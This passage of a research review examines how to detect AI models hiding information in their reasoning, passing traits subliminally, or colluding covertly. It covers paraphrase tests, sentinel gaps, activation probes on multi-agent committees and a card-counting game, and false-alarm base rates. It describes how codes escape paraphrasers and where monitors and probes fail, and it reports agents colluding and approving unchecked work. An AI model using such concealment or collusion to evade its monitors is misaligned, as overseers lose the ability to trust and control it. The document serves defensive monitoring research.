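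The auditor also has to pick a task for which the hidden information is useful. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone could construct a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them. A watermark is a simple example of such a message. Adding tasks to the list can reduce the number of messages that escape detection but can't eliminate them.

Some messages are useless until the receiver has another piece of information. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit records whether it matches a coin toss that the receiver will see only after deployment. During the audit, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the right answer is, so the receiver gains nothing from it. Once the receiver sees the coin toss, it can use the bit to work out the answer. Anwar and colleagues warn that a model's awareness of being tested could serve the same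 purpose as the coin toss.

A receiver could also do badly on purpose. The researchers think this is harder in this test than in most, because a model that completely ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to gain about as much as the sentinel does, and the auditor can keep the sentinel's identity secret.

### Training on paraphrases

Anthropic has used a different test, which needs no sentinel. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, examined whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid reasoning in how it wrote its text. For example, a model might use a bulleted list to store a 0 and a numbered list to store a 1, then refer back to the list.

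Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 reasoning traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 had solved math problems correctly. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7's base model to imitate the original traces and another to imitate the paraphrases. If the originals relied on a code that paraphrasing destroys, the second copy should solve fewer problems.

The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The original and paraphrased traces also led to very similar accuracy when Roger used four weaker base models. Copies that learned to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 first, did poorly. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, not just the extra time.

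Roger estimated how much hidden reasoning could have escaped detection. If the paraphrases broke at least 20% of the link between wording and later reasoning, the whole link should add at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 points of accuracy, whereas reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. But the 20% figure is a judgement from reading the paraphrases, and Roger acknowledges that a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit.

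The estimate also leaves out sampling error. A limit of 7 points implies an observed difference of about 1.4 points. If each copy solved 80% of 1,500 independent problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. The true difference could then plausibly be 4 points, raising the limit to about 20. The experiment is good evidence that the model's mathematics did not depend mainly on a code in its wording, but it does not rule out a minor one.

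The two copies can perform equally well even if the original outputs contain a code. The paraphraser might keep the code, or change it in a consistent way that the second copy can learn, for example by turning every bulleted list into a numbered one and vice versa. The base model might be unable to learn the code from 10,000 examples, so neither copy would benefit from it. This is less of a worry if the copy trained on the originals performs nearly as well as the model that wrote them. A code might also have helped the original model discover good methods that still work in plain language.

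A drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous. The paraphraser may have left out necessary steps, or written in a style that is harder for the base model to imitate. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while the model is still working has the same problem. In an exploratory experiment, Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing.

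Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes the six codes they had planted in loan summaries. They adapted one set of paraphrasing instructions from Roger's and wrote a more aggressive set meant to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the receiver made the right decision after each kind of paraphrase, compared with 100% of the time with the original summaries.

| Code for nationality | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
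|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted list | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral memo or invented problems | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase removed only one code completely. Neither version had much effect on the last two codes, and a good paraphrase should not be expected to remove them, because they are part of the meaning. The aggressive version damaged the content of about 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one summary, the aggressive version changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount.

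This shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it does in practice. The researchers taught the codes directly, and codes that develop by themselves may be less robust. A mathematical trace probably offers fewer ways to hide information in meaning than a loan summary does. The researchers also did not repeat Roger's full procedure of training two copies.

Paraphrasing may be more useful as a remedy. On the coin task, Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap while keeping the receiver's answers the same. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning usable to the sentinel.

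Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, now regularly include a search for encoded reasoning. The cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview both have a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that the section is meant to rule out steganographic communication. Anwar and colleagues describe the Opus 4.6 test as a comparison of original and paraphrased traces, and say that Anthropic is the only leading developer to have published such evaluations. "Ruling out" is too strong for this method, because a code that survives paraphrasing would give the same result as no code.

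### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A text can also change a model that trains on it without containing anything a reader could use. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trains on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When someone later asks the student for its favourite animal, it may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

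Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the share of answers that named the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%. Filters had removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, and language models that examined the lists could not reliably detect the trait. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

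This last finding suggests an explanation that involves no code. Adjusting a network to favor owls slightly changes all its outputs, including the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers most easily by making a similar adjustment. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher is a slightly adjusted copy of the student's starting model, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher. The proof does not strictly cover a teacher that is only following an instruction, and it does not establish how large the effect will be.

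Later researchers disagreed about the mechanism. One proposal was that certain number tokens are entangled with certain words, so that whatever makes "owl" more likely also makes those numbers more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect does not require such entanglement. They traced the effect to a few places in each list where teachers with different preferences would have picked different tokens. When the student's training skipped those tokens, most of the effect disappeared. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, also usually suppressed it.

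*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. If this is right, whether a trait passes to the student depends on the training method as well as the numbers. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

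Showing the numbers to a receiver and a sentinel, as in the loan and coin experiments, would probably not reveal the trait, because the student acquires it by training on them. An auditor would have to train models on the numbers and then test their behaviour. If one student shared the teacher's base model and another did not, probably only the first would acquire the trait. The result would resemble a steganographic gap, although nobody had designed a code and there is no sign that the teacher intended to communicate.

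## What do tests on a model's activations detect?

An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads or writes. In principle, this could expose a sender whose text looks exactly like an innocent model's, because the sender still has to work out what to hide and how. Researchers have built such tests for groups of AI agents that secretly collude, and some of the tests are nearly perfect on some benchmarks. But the evidence so far suggests that they mostly detect that someone told an agent to collude, rather than detecting an encoded message.

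### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. For every token a language model processes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the open model Qwen3-32B. A researcher records this list at a chosen layer and token for many texts and labels each text by whether it has some property. The researcher then fits a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability:

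p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. This is a linear probe. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score of a new text is how far its activations lie along that direction.

Suppose the lender's auditor trains a probe on the first model's activations to tell whether a loan file records a default. The probe will probably succeed, because the model has just read the file. It would succeed just as well if the model ignored the record and the model's word counts had nothing to do with defaults. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, let alone passes it to another model.

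A failed probe shows even less. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, it means only that a linear probe could not find the property where the researcher looked. For example, no linear probe can detect whether two on-off features agree, because no weighted sum of the two separates the cases where they match from those where they differ.

### Random labels

A probe can also be accurate because it learned the task itself, relying little on what the model had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes to predict random labels, with each word keeping the same label in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them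 right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

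*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the random-label task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. The score on this task therefore depends on how easily a probe can recover the word from the activations, as well as on the probe itself.

The random labels also have to preserve the suspected shortcut, so that a probe trained on them can still use it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from a model's internal states during its reasoning. A probe could do fairly well just by learning that some positions in the reasoning succeed more often than others. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average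 of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were detecting more than position. For a collusion probe, the obvious shortcut is to detect the instruction to collude, and shuffling labels among words would not reveal this.

### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

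*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Across 300 film reviews, some activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations. Results that are far above chance, but no better than the same analysis gives on a random network, are more troublesome.

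A random network can support an accurate probe because it still turns different words into different numbers. The probe can then learn that "dreadful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The activations do contain this information, but it came from the text, and the network did nothing useful with it. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the model. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

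The problem also affects methods that don't start with a label. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature, then test whether the description helps identify the words that activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The trained and randomised versions often had similar scores, especially for the largest model. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed in fresh random numbers each time a word occurred.

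The descriptions of the random networks' features were correct. Most of these features responded to one or a few words, which is easy to describe and requires no training. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but stayed simple in the random ones. An auditor who finds a feature that seems to represent a secret signal should therefore check whether a randomised copy of the model has an equally convincing one.

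### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes. This is the same idea as scrambling the word counts in the loan summaries. A common method erases the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w · h) w,

where w has been scaled to length one. The new activations score zero on the probe. If this changes the model's behaviour more than erasing a random direction does, the model was probably using something that lies along the probe's direction.

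If changing the activations doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the information. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that one can compensate when a researcher disables another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that erasing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the property. A change in behaviour can also mislead, because artificial activations may switch on a pathway the model does not normally use. A model can also use information in its own decisions without sending it to anyone.

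### Probes on a committee

Collusion involves several agents, so Rose and colleagues put a probe on each agent and combined the scores. Their benchmark, NARCBench, includes 50 committee decisions in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients receives a liver. Four agents discuss the case in public for three rounds and then vote. In the collusion runs, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and first agree in private on how to do it.

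The researchers kept the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their target and showed some sign of coordinating. They trained the probe on these runs to tell colluders from honest agents, using activations from the end of each agent's messages.

The auditor doesn't know which agents are colluding, or how many. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, so there are many alternatives to the hypothesis that nobody is colluding, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't determine which test is best. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case. The right choice depends on how many agents collude and how much collusion raises their scores.

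They compared five statistics. If s₁ to s₄ are the agents' scores from highest to lowest, the two simplest are

S_peak = s₁

S_split = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2.

If four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0, the peak is 2.0 and the split is 1.7. If all four score 2.0, perhaps because the case they are discussing involves fraud, the peak is still 2.0 but the split is zero. Another statistic measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe. The remaining two are classifiers trained on the scores or activations of the whole group.

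The split assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, drop this assumption by using a scan statistic, a method for finding an unusual subset of any size. For every possible group C, it calculates

S(C) = (mean score in C − mean score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the group. The auditor picks the group with the highest value. If five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the value is about 2.0 for one of the high scorers alone, 3.3 for the pair and 2.2 for the pair plus one other agent, so the scan picks the pair.

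### From committees to a card game

On committee topics that the probe had not seen in training, every statistic had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on all four models Rose and colleagues tested. They then applied the same probes, without further training, to a game of blackjack. One player tracks which cards have appeared and uses ordinary table talk to signal to a partner when the remaining cards favour a big bet. The pair agree on a new code before each game. Two honest agents play at the same table. The test used 20 games with a colluding pair and 20 without.

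| Statistic | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Similarity of activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on activations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The best statistic for each model therefore had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, but an auditor would have to choose a statistic before seeing the results. The choice matters a great deal for GPT-OSS, though hardly at all for Qwen and Llama. The similarity of activations, the only statistic that worked well on GPT-OSS, was the worst one on DeepSeek.

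Performance was lower on six other tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The best statistic for each model averaged between 0.72 and 0.93.

Monitors that read only the table talk had more trouble. When told only to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games. After seeing examples from the committee task, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs with no false alarms. When Rose and colleagues described the threat and gave it examples of other card-counting conversations with different codes, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms, so the text did contain enough evidence to detect the collusion.

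### An attempt is not a message received

The card game allows a direct check on whether the partner received the signals. If the partner did, the bets should rise and fall with the state of the cards. The correlation between the two averaged 0.42, but it was above 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 games and was −0.88 in one. Rose and colleagues read the games with lower correlations and found that the pairs were still trying to use their code but doing it badly.

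Where the AUROC was 1.00, every colluding game scored higher than every honest game, even when the partner's bets did not follow the cards, so the scores cannot depend on successful communication. They might reflect the effort of encoding and decoding, as Rose and colleagues suggest, or just the players' instructions. The colluders were told that they belonged to a secret team and how to avoid suspicion, while the honest players were told to play and chat.

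The researchers tried to keep the committee probe from learning such differences by varying the names, motives and style of the instructions and giving all four agents the same last prompt before the vote. But the secret instructions were still in the colluders' context, and a language model's activations depend on everything in its context.

Rose and colleagues also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. This is a weak control because neither half had received instructions to collude, so the result would have been the same even if the main probe detected only those instructions.

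### Collusion without instructions

A probe that has learned to detect instructions should do badly when agents collude without them. Rose and colleagues tested this in a setting devised by Xinrui Shi and others, in which two agents have to judge each other's work. A bug limits the length of their messages, so they can't send each other enough to check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the other's work anyway.

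Three of the five statistics were at chance when trained on the committees, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.51. The similarity of activations scored 0.64 and the classifier on activations 0.73. These two higher scores may reflect a weak common signal, but it isn't clear what the signal would be. Rose and colleagues say the agents might have colluded deliberately or just shown poor judgement. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any explicit reasoning about colluding.

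Mohsin and Rahman ran their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues released, and it also scored at chance (0.50). A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89 on the same episodes, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

Rose and colleagues also imitated the incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to help each other attack Hugging Face. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but these numbers mean very little because only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for the others. The probe also came from a different model, whose lists of activations were longer and had to be cut short. There is no reason to expect the numbers in one model's list to mean the same as those in another's.

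### Agents who refused

Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refused the secret instruction, to separate receiving the instruction from deciding to follow it. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. The refusers got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. Other agents had an honest reason to coordinate in private. The study ran 2,500 committee episodes and another 1,476 in which a board reviewed a flawed piece of code.

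Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe by Rose and colleagues' method, with colluders as positive examples and uninstructed agents as negative ones. The probe could not tell colluders from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46, slightly below chance), and it did little better with agents that were coordinating honestly (0.60).

A second published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no special instructions.

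They also trained a classifier using only the length of the messages, the speaking order, the number of messages and the size of the group. It separated colluders from uninstructed agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54. A high score on the usual comparison, between colluders and uninstructed agents, is therefore not evidence that a test detects an agent's intentions.

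Including refusers and honest coordinators among the negative training examples produced a much better probe, which separated colluders from refusers perfectly (1.00). But the refusers' prompts contained the extra sentence, so the probe might have learned to detect prompts that contain an instruction but not that sentence.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore reran the model on the same public messages after deleting the secret instruction and the private conversation from its context. The AUROC fell to 0.61. When they repeated this on the code reviews and on two other models, the AUROC fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80. So the instruction accounts for most but not all of the signal. Part of the fall may have another cause, since the probe's training data included no colluders' messages without the instruction.

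Comparing agents that had the same prompt in the collusion runs avoids this complication. Some of them made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe tended to score runs in which the colluders acted higher than runs in which they did not (AUROC 0.78), but it still flagged 59% of the runs in which they did not act, compared with 5% of refusals.

Similar problems affect probes for deception by a single model. Mohsin and Rahman cite Sachin Kumar, who found that such probes respond to a prompt that calls for deception whether or not the model then deceives. They also cite Gerard Boxo and colleagues, whose probes lost 10 to 30 AUROC points when the researchers removed the words that stated the behaviour.

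### Reading the result of the vote

A monitor can also score well by detecting the outcome. In these benchmarks, collusion counts as successful if all the colluders vote for the target. Mohsin and Rahman tried a rule that flags an episode if anyone voted for the target, which requires no access to the model. After the vote, the rule had an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, it found no collusion because there were no votes to check. For two language models that judged the public conversation, the AUROC was 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it.

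Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues' description is less clear, since one passage says they took the activations from the three rounds of discussion before the vote. But they did discard runs in which the colluders failed to vote for the target, which removes failed attempts from the data. In Mohsin and Rahman's own episodes, 588 of 1,000 attempts failed. Mohsin and Rahman score every attempt before the vote, because a useful monitor should catch failed attempts too.

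They also question the finding that probes beat monitors that read the conversation. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the conversation contained little evidence of collusion. To estimate how well any text monitor could do, they labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on the positions of all the members in every round. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.99 for the improved probe. The text monitors may therefore have done worse because they lacked evidence, not because they read the conversation poorly. The probe had an advantage because it could detect the secret instruction, which never appears in the conversation.

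The same applies to the scan statistic. Combined with the improved probe, it identified exactly the right agents before the vote, without using their number as an input. On this benchmark, those agents are also the ones that received the instruction.

### What is left without the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman then looked for evidence of the decision to collude. They instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was their own. By the strict definition, which required both a private agreement and a vote for the target, 674 agents joined. Another 560 refused. A probe trained to separate these groups cannot rely on the instruction, because every agent received it.

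This choice probe separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated the original colluders from the original refusers (0.93), although its training data did not include the sentence about refusing. With the instruction and private messages deleted, it still scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the improved probe.

In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model's weights, and no prompt mentioned it. They trained one version of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. In scenarios not used to train either version, the one trained on colluders voted for the target 96% of the time and the honest one never did. The improved probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, and the choice probe did so with an AUROC of 0.93.

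The table shows what the two groups in each comparison differ in, and so what a high score could mean.

| Groups compared | What differs between them | Improved probe | Choice probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | The refusal sentence, the goal, the decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages deleted | What the agents wrote | 0.61 | 0.73 |
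| Joiners and refusers, same prompt | The decision, and what it led them to write | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Goal in the weights and honest training | The goal, the decision, traces of the training text | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The comparison of joiners and refusers is the best evidence of a decision, because the prompts are identical. But the agents chose for themselves whether to join, so the comparison is not strictly an experiment, and those who joined may have faced scenarios in which joining seemed more reasonable. The private messages are also still in the context. The choice probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, and Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it detects agreeing to something in private more than having a covert aim.

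The instruction can't explain the result of 0.73, but differences in the text still could. With the instruction and the private messages removed, the colluders and refusers differ only in their own words, so the probe must be detecting something about how the model processes those words. A good classifier that uses only the text might find some of the same differences.

The 0.995 score is evidence of a goal, but not necessarily of a decision. It also reflects more than what the agents said in public. On messages written before any of the colluders had argued for the target in public, the improved probe still scored 0.99 and the choice probe 0.89. When Mohsin and Rahman also excluded everything after the first private argument for the target, the scores were 0.97 and 0.67, and the 0.67 is compatible with chance. Another possible explanation is that training on colluders' replies changes the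 activations in a way unrelated to a goal, such as by giving the model a tendency towards their tone. The honest version controls for the effect of extra training but not for tone.

Mohsin and Rahman also changed the activations. When they erased the improved probe's direction while colluders were writing, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction did not reduce collusion (43%). Adding the probe's direction to refusers did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it colludes, but the direction isn't enough to cause collusion by itself.

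They think the probes mainly detect an active goal of colluding that the agent has not refused. This would explain why the improved probe does so badly when the instruction is deleted, which also removes the goal, and so well when the goal is in the weights. They acknowledge that they did not test this directly. On this interpretation, the probes are more useful than the term "instruction detectors" suggests. An operator who wrote the prompts gains nothing from a probe that detects them, but a probe might reveal that an attacker has slipped an instruction to an agent. It would not reveal whether the agent intends to obey. The choice probe is the best effort to detect that intention, but it misses more than half of all attempts to collude when false alarms are limited to 1% of innocent episodes.

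### Collusion and encoded messages

Agents can collude without a code. The committee members in these studies planned in plain English over a private channel, and their public statements concealed their motives but contained no hidden message. A probe that identified every colluding member would therefore not have detected any steganography. The card game did involve a code, but the labels recorded whether a pair was trying to cheat, so the probes' success there is also evidence about detecting collusion rather than detecting the code.

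A code can also exist without collusion. If the lender's first model came to reveal defaults through word counts because of a quirk of style, with no instruction or goal to collude, a collusion probe would have no collusion to detect. But the probe might well flag a model that had been instructed to leak the defaults and wasn't doing so.

To look for the message itself, the auditor could train a probe on the activations of the second model, which sees only the summaries. The auditor would again toss a coin to decide which files record a default, then train the probe to recover the result of the toss. Success would show that the summaries carry the information, but the probe might have worked out the code itself. The auditor should therefore train the same kind of probe on a similar model that does not know the code, much as Anwar and colleagues compare a receiver with a sentinel. If only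 the probe on the second model can recover the default, and it fails once the auditor scrambles the word counts, the second model is probably decoding the word counts. Erasing the probe's direction from the second model's activations would then test whether the decoded information affects that model's loan decisions.

Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman ran an experiment of this kind. Such an experiment would also require access to the receiver's activations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* notes that developers have such access to their own models, as does anyone running an open-weight model. An auditor whose suspect is sending messages to another company's agent would have only the sender's activations.

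## How many false alarms would a monitor raise in real use?

Nearly all the alarms from a monitor with a 1% false positive rate could be false, even if the monitor works as well as it did in testing. The collusion benchmarks contained roughly one real case for every one or two innocent ones, but hidden messages would probably be much rarer among the texts AI agents produce in real use. The rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that come from innocent text.

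### Forty-five real alarms in ten thousand

The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on three numbers. Let π be the prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are real, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Real cases that the monitor flags make up πR of the total, and innocent cases that it flags make up (1 − π)F, so

PPV = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose an operator collects a million transcripts, 100 of which carry covert signals. This prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure. Mohsin and Rahman measured a recall of 0.45 for their choice probe at a false positive rate of 1%, although they were detecting attempts to collude, not encoded messages. At those rates, the monitor would flag 45 of the 100 real cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent transcripts. Only one alarm in 223 would be real, a PPV of about 0.4%. At ten minutes per alarm,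 a reviewer would need nearly 1,700 hours to find the 45 signals, and the monitor would miss the other 55.

The same probe has a PPV of 96% on its own benchmark, where it raises 450 real alarms in 1,000 attempts to collude and 19 false ones in 1,900 innocent episodes.

For half the alarms in the million transcripts to be real, there could be only 45 false ones. That requires a false positive rate of 45/999,900, or about 0.0045%. The rate would have to be even lower in practice, because raising the threshold also lowers recall. When Mohsin and Rahman capped the false positive rate at 0.1%, the choice probe's recall fell to 0.24. The table shows the PPV at both settings.

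| Prevalence | 1% false positives, recall 0.45 | 0.1% false positives, recall 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

An alarm at the 1% setting is still fairly strong evidence of a signal, because it multiplies the odds by R/F, or 45. But the odds were only 1 to 9,999 beforehand, so they are about 1 to 222 afterwards. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence against a signal, lowering the chance of one from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

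Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about attacks on computer networks. His example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though the best came close to the target.

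A low PPV may also make reviewers less careful. Axelsson cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most of them stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. At the time, nobody had run such experiments in computer security, but a reviewer who had read 200 innocent transcripts in a row probably wouldn't read the next one carefully.

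### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Every false positive rate from 0 to 100% counts equally. An operator with a million transcripts can use only the part of the curve below 1%, which contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC because it takes up a hundredth of the graph's width.

Comparing detectors by AUROC can therefore rank them in the wrong order. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, a simple word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.68, while a probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.78. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the word-counting classifier caught 20% of attempts to collude and the probe caught 6%.

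Rose and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. On the six tasks that included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, their split statistic had an AUROC of 0.92 with Llama-3.1-70B, but caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false alarm rate. That recall is close to what would be expected if the scores of innocent and colluding groups followed two bell curves of the same width. The table gives the recall for other values under that assumption.

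| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.0045% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 27% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 68% |

The last column is the least reliable because it depends on the most extreme scores of innocent outputs, which are often more common in real data than in a bell curve.

### How many innocent cases a test needs

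Those six tasks comprise 72 runs, half of them without collusion, so there are at most 36 innocent runs. A single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%, so a 1% limit allows none, and the threshold has to be above the highest innocent score. Recall at that threshold is easy to measure, but the false positive rate is not, because the researchers set the threshold so that there would be no false alarms. A 37th innocent run would be as likely as any of the others to have the highest score, so on average it would have a 1 in 37 chance of raising a false alarm.

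If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 36 innocent cases, f is about 8%, which would mean 80,000 false alarms in a million transcripts. Rose and colleagues report that one of their statistics has perfect recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on the card game, but with only 20 honest games, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

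An auditor needs about 300 innocent cases without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is probably below 1%, about 3,000 to show that it is probably below 0.1%, and about 67,000 for 0.0045%. Mohsin and Rahman used 1,900 innocent episodes for their results at 1%, which allows 19 false alarms, and 3,894 for those at 0.1%, which allows about four. Four false alarms in 3,894 episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 0.26%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because all the episodes came from the same 50 committee scenarios and are not fully independent.

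If signals are rare, the operator can estimate the monitor's false positive rate without knowing which texts are innocent. Nearly every alarm is then false, so the share of texts flagged is close to that rate. In the example, the monitor flags 1.004% of the transcripts, and its false positive rate is 1%.

### Two million images from eBay

The false alarm rate in real use can be far from the rate measured in advance, as a search for hidden messages in online images shows. US news reports had claimed that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites. To check, Provos and Honeyman downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions and looked for traces of the message-hiding programs JSteg, JPHide and an old version of OutGuess (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001).

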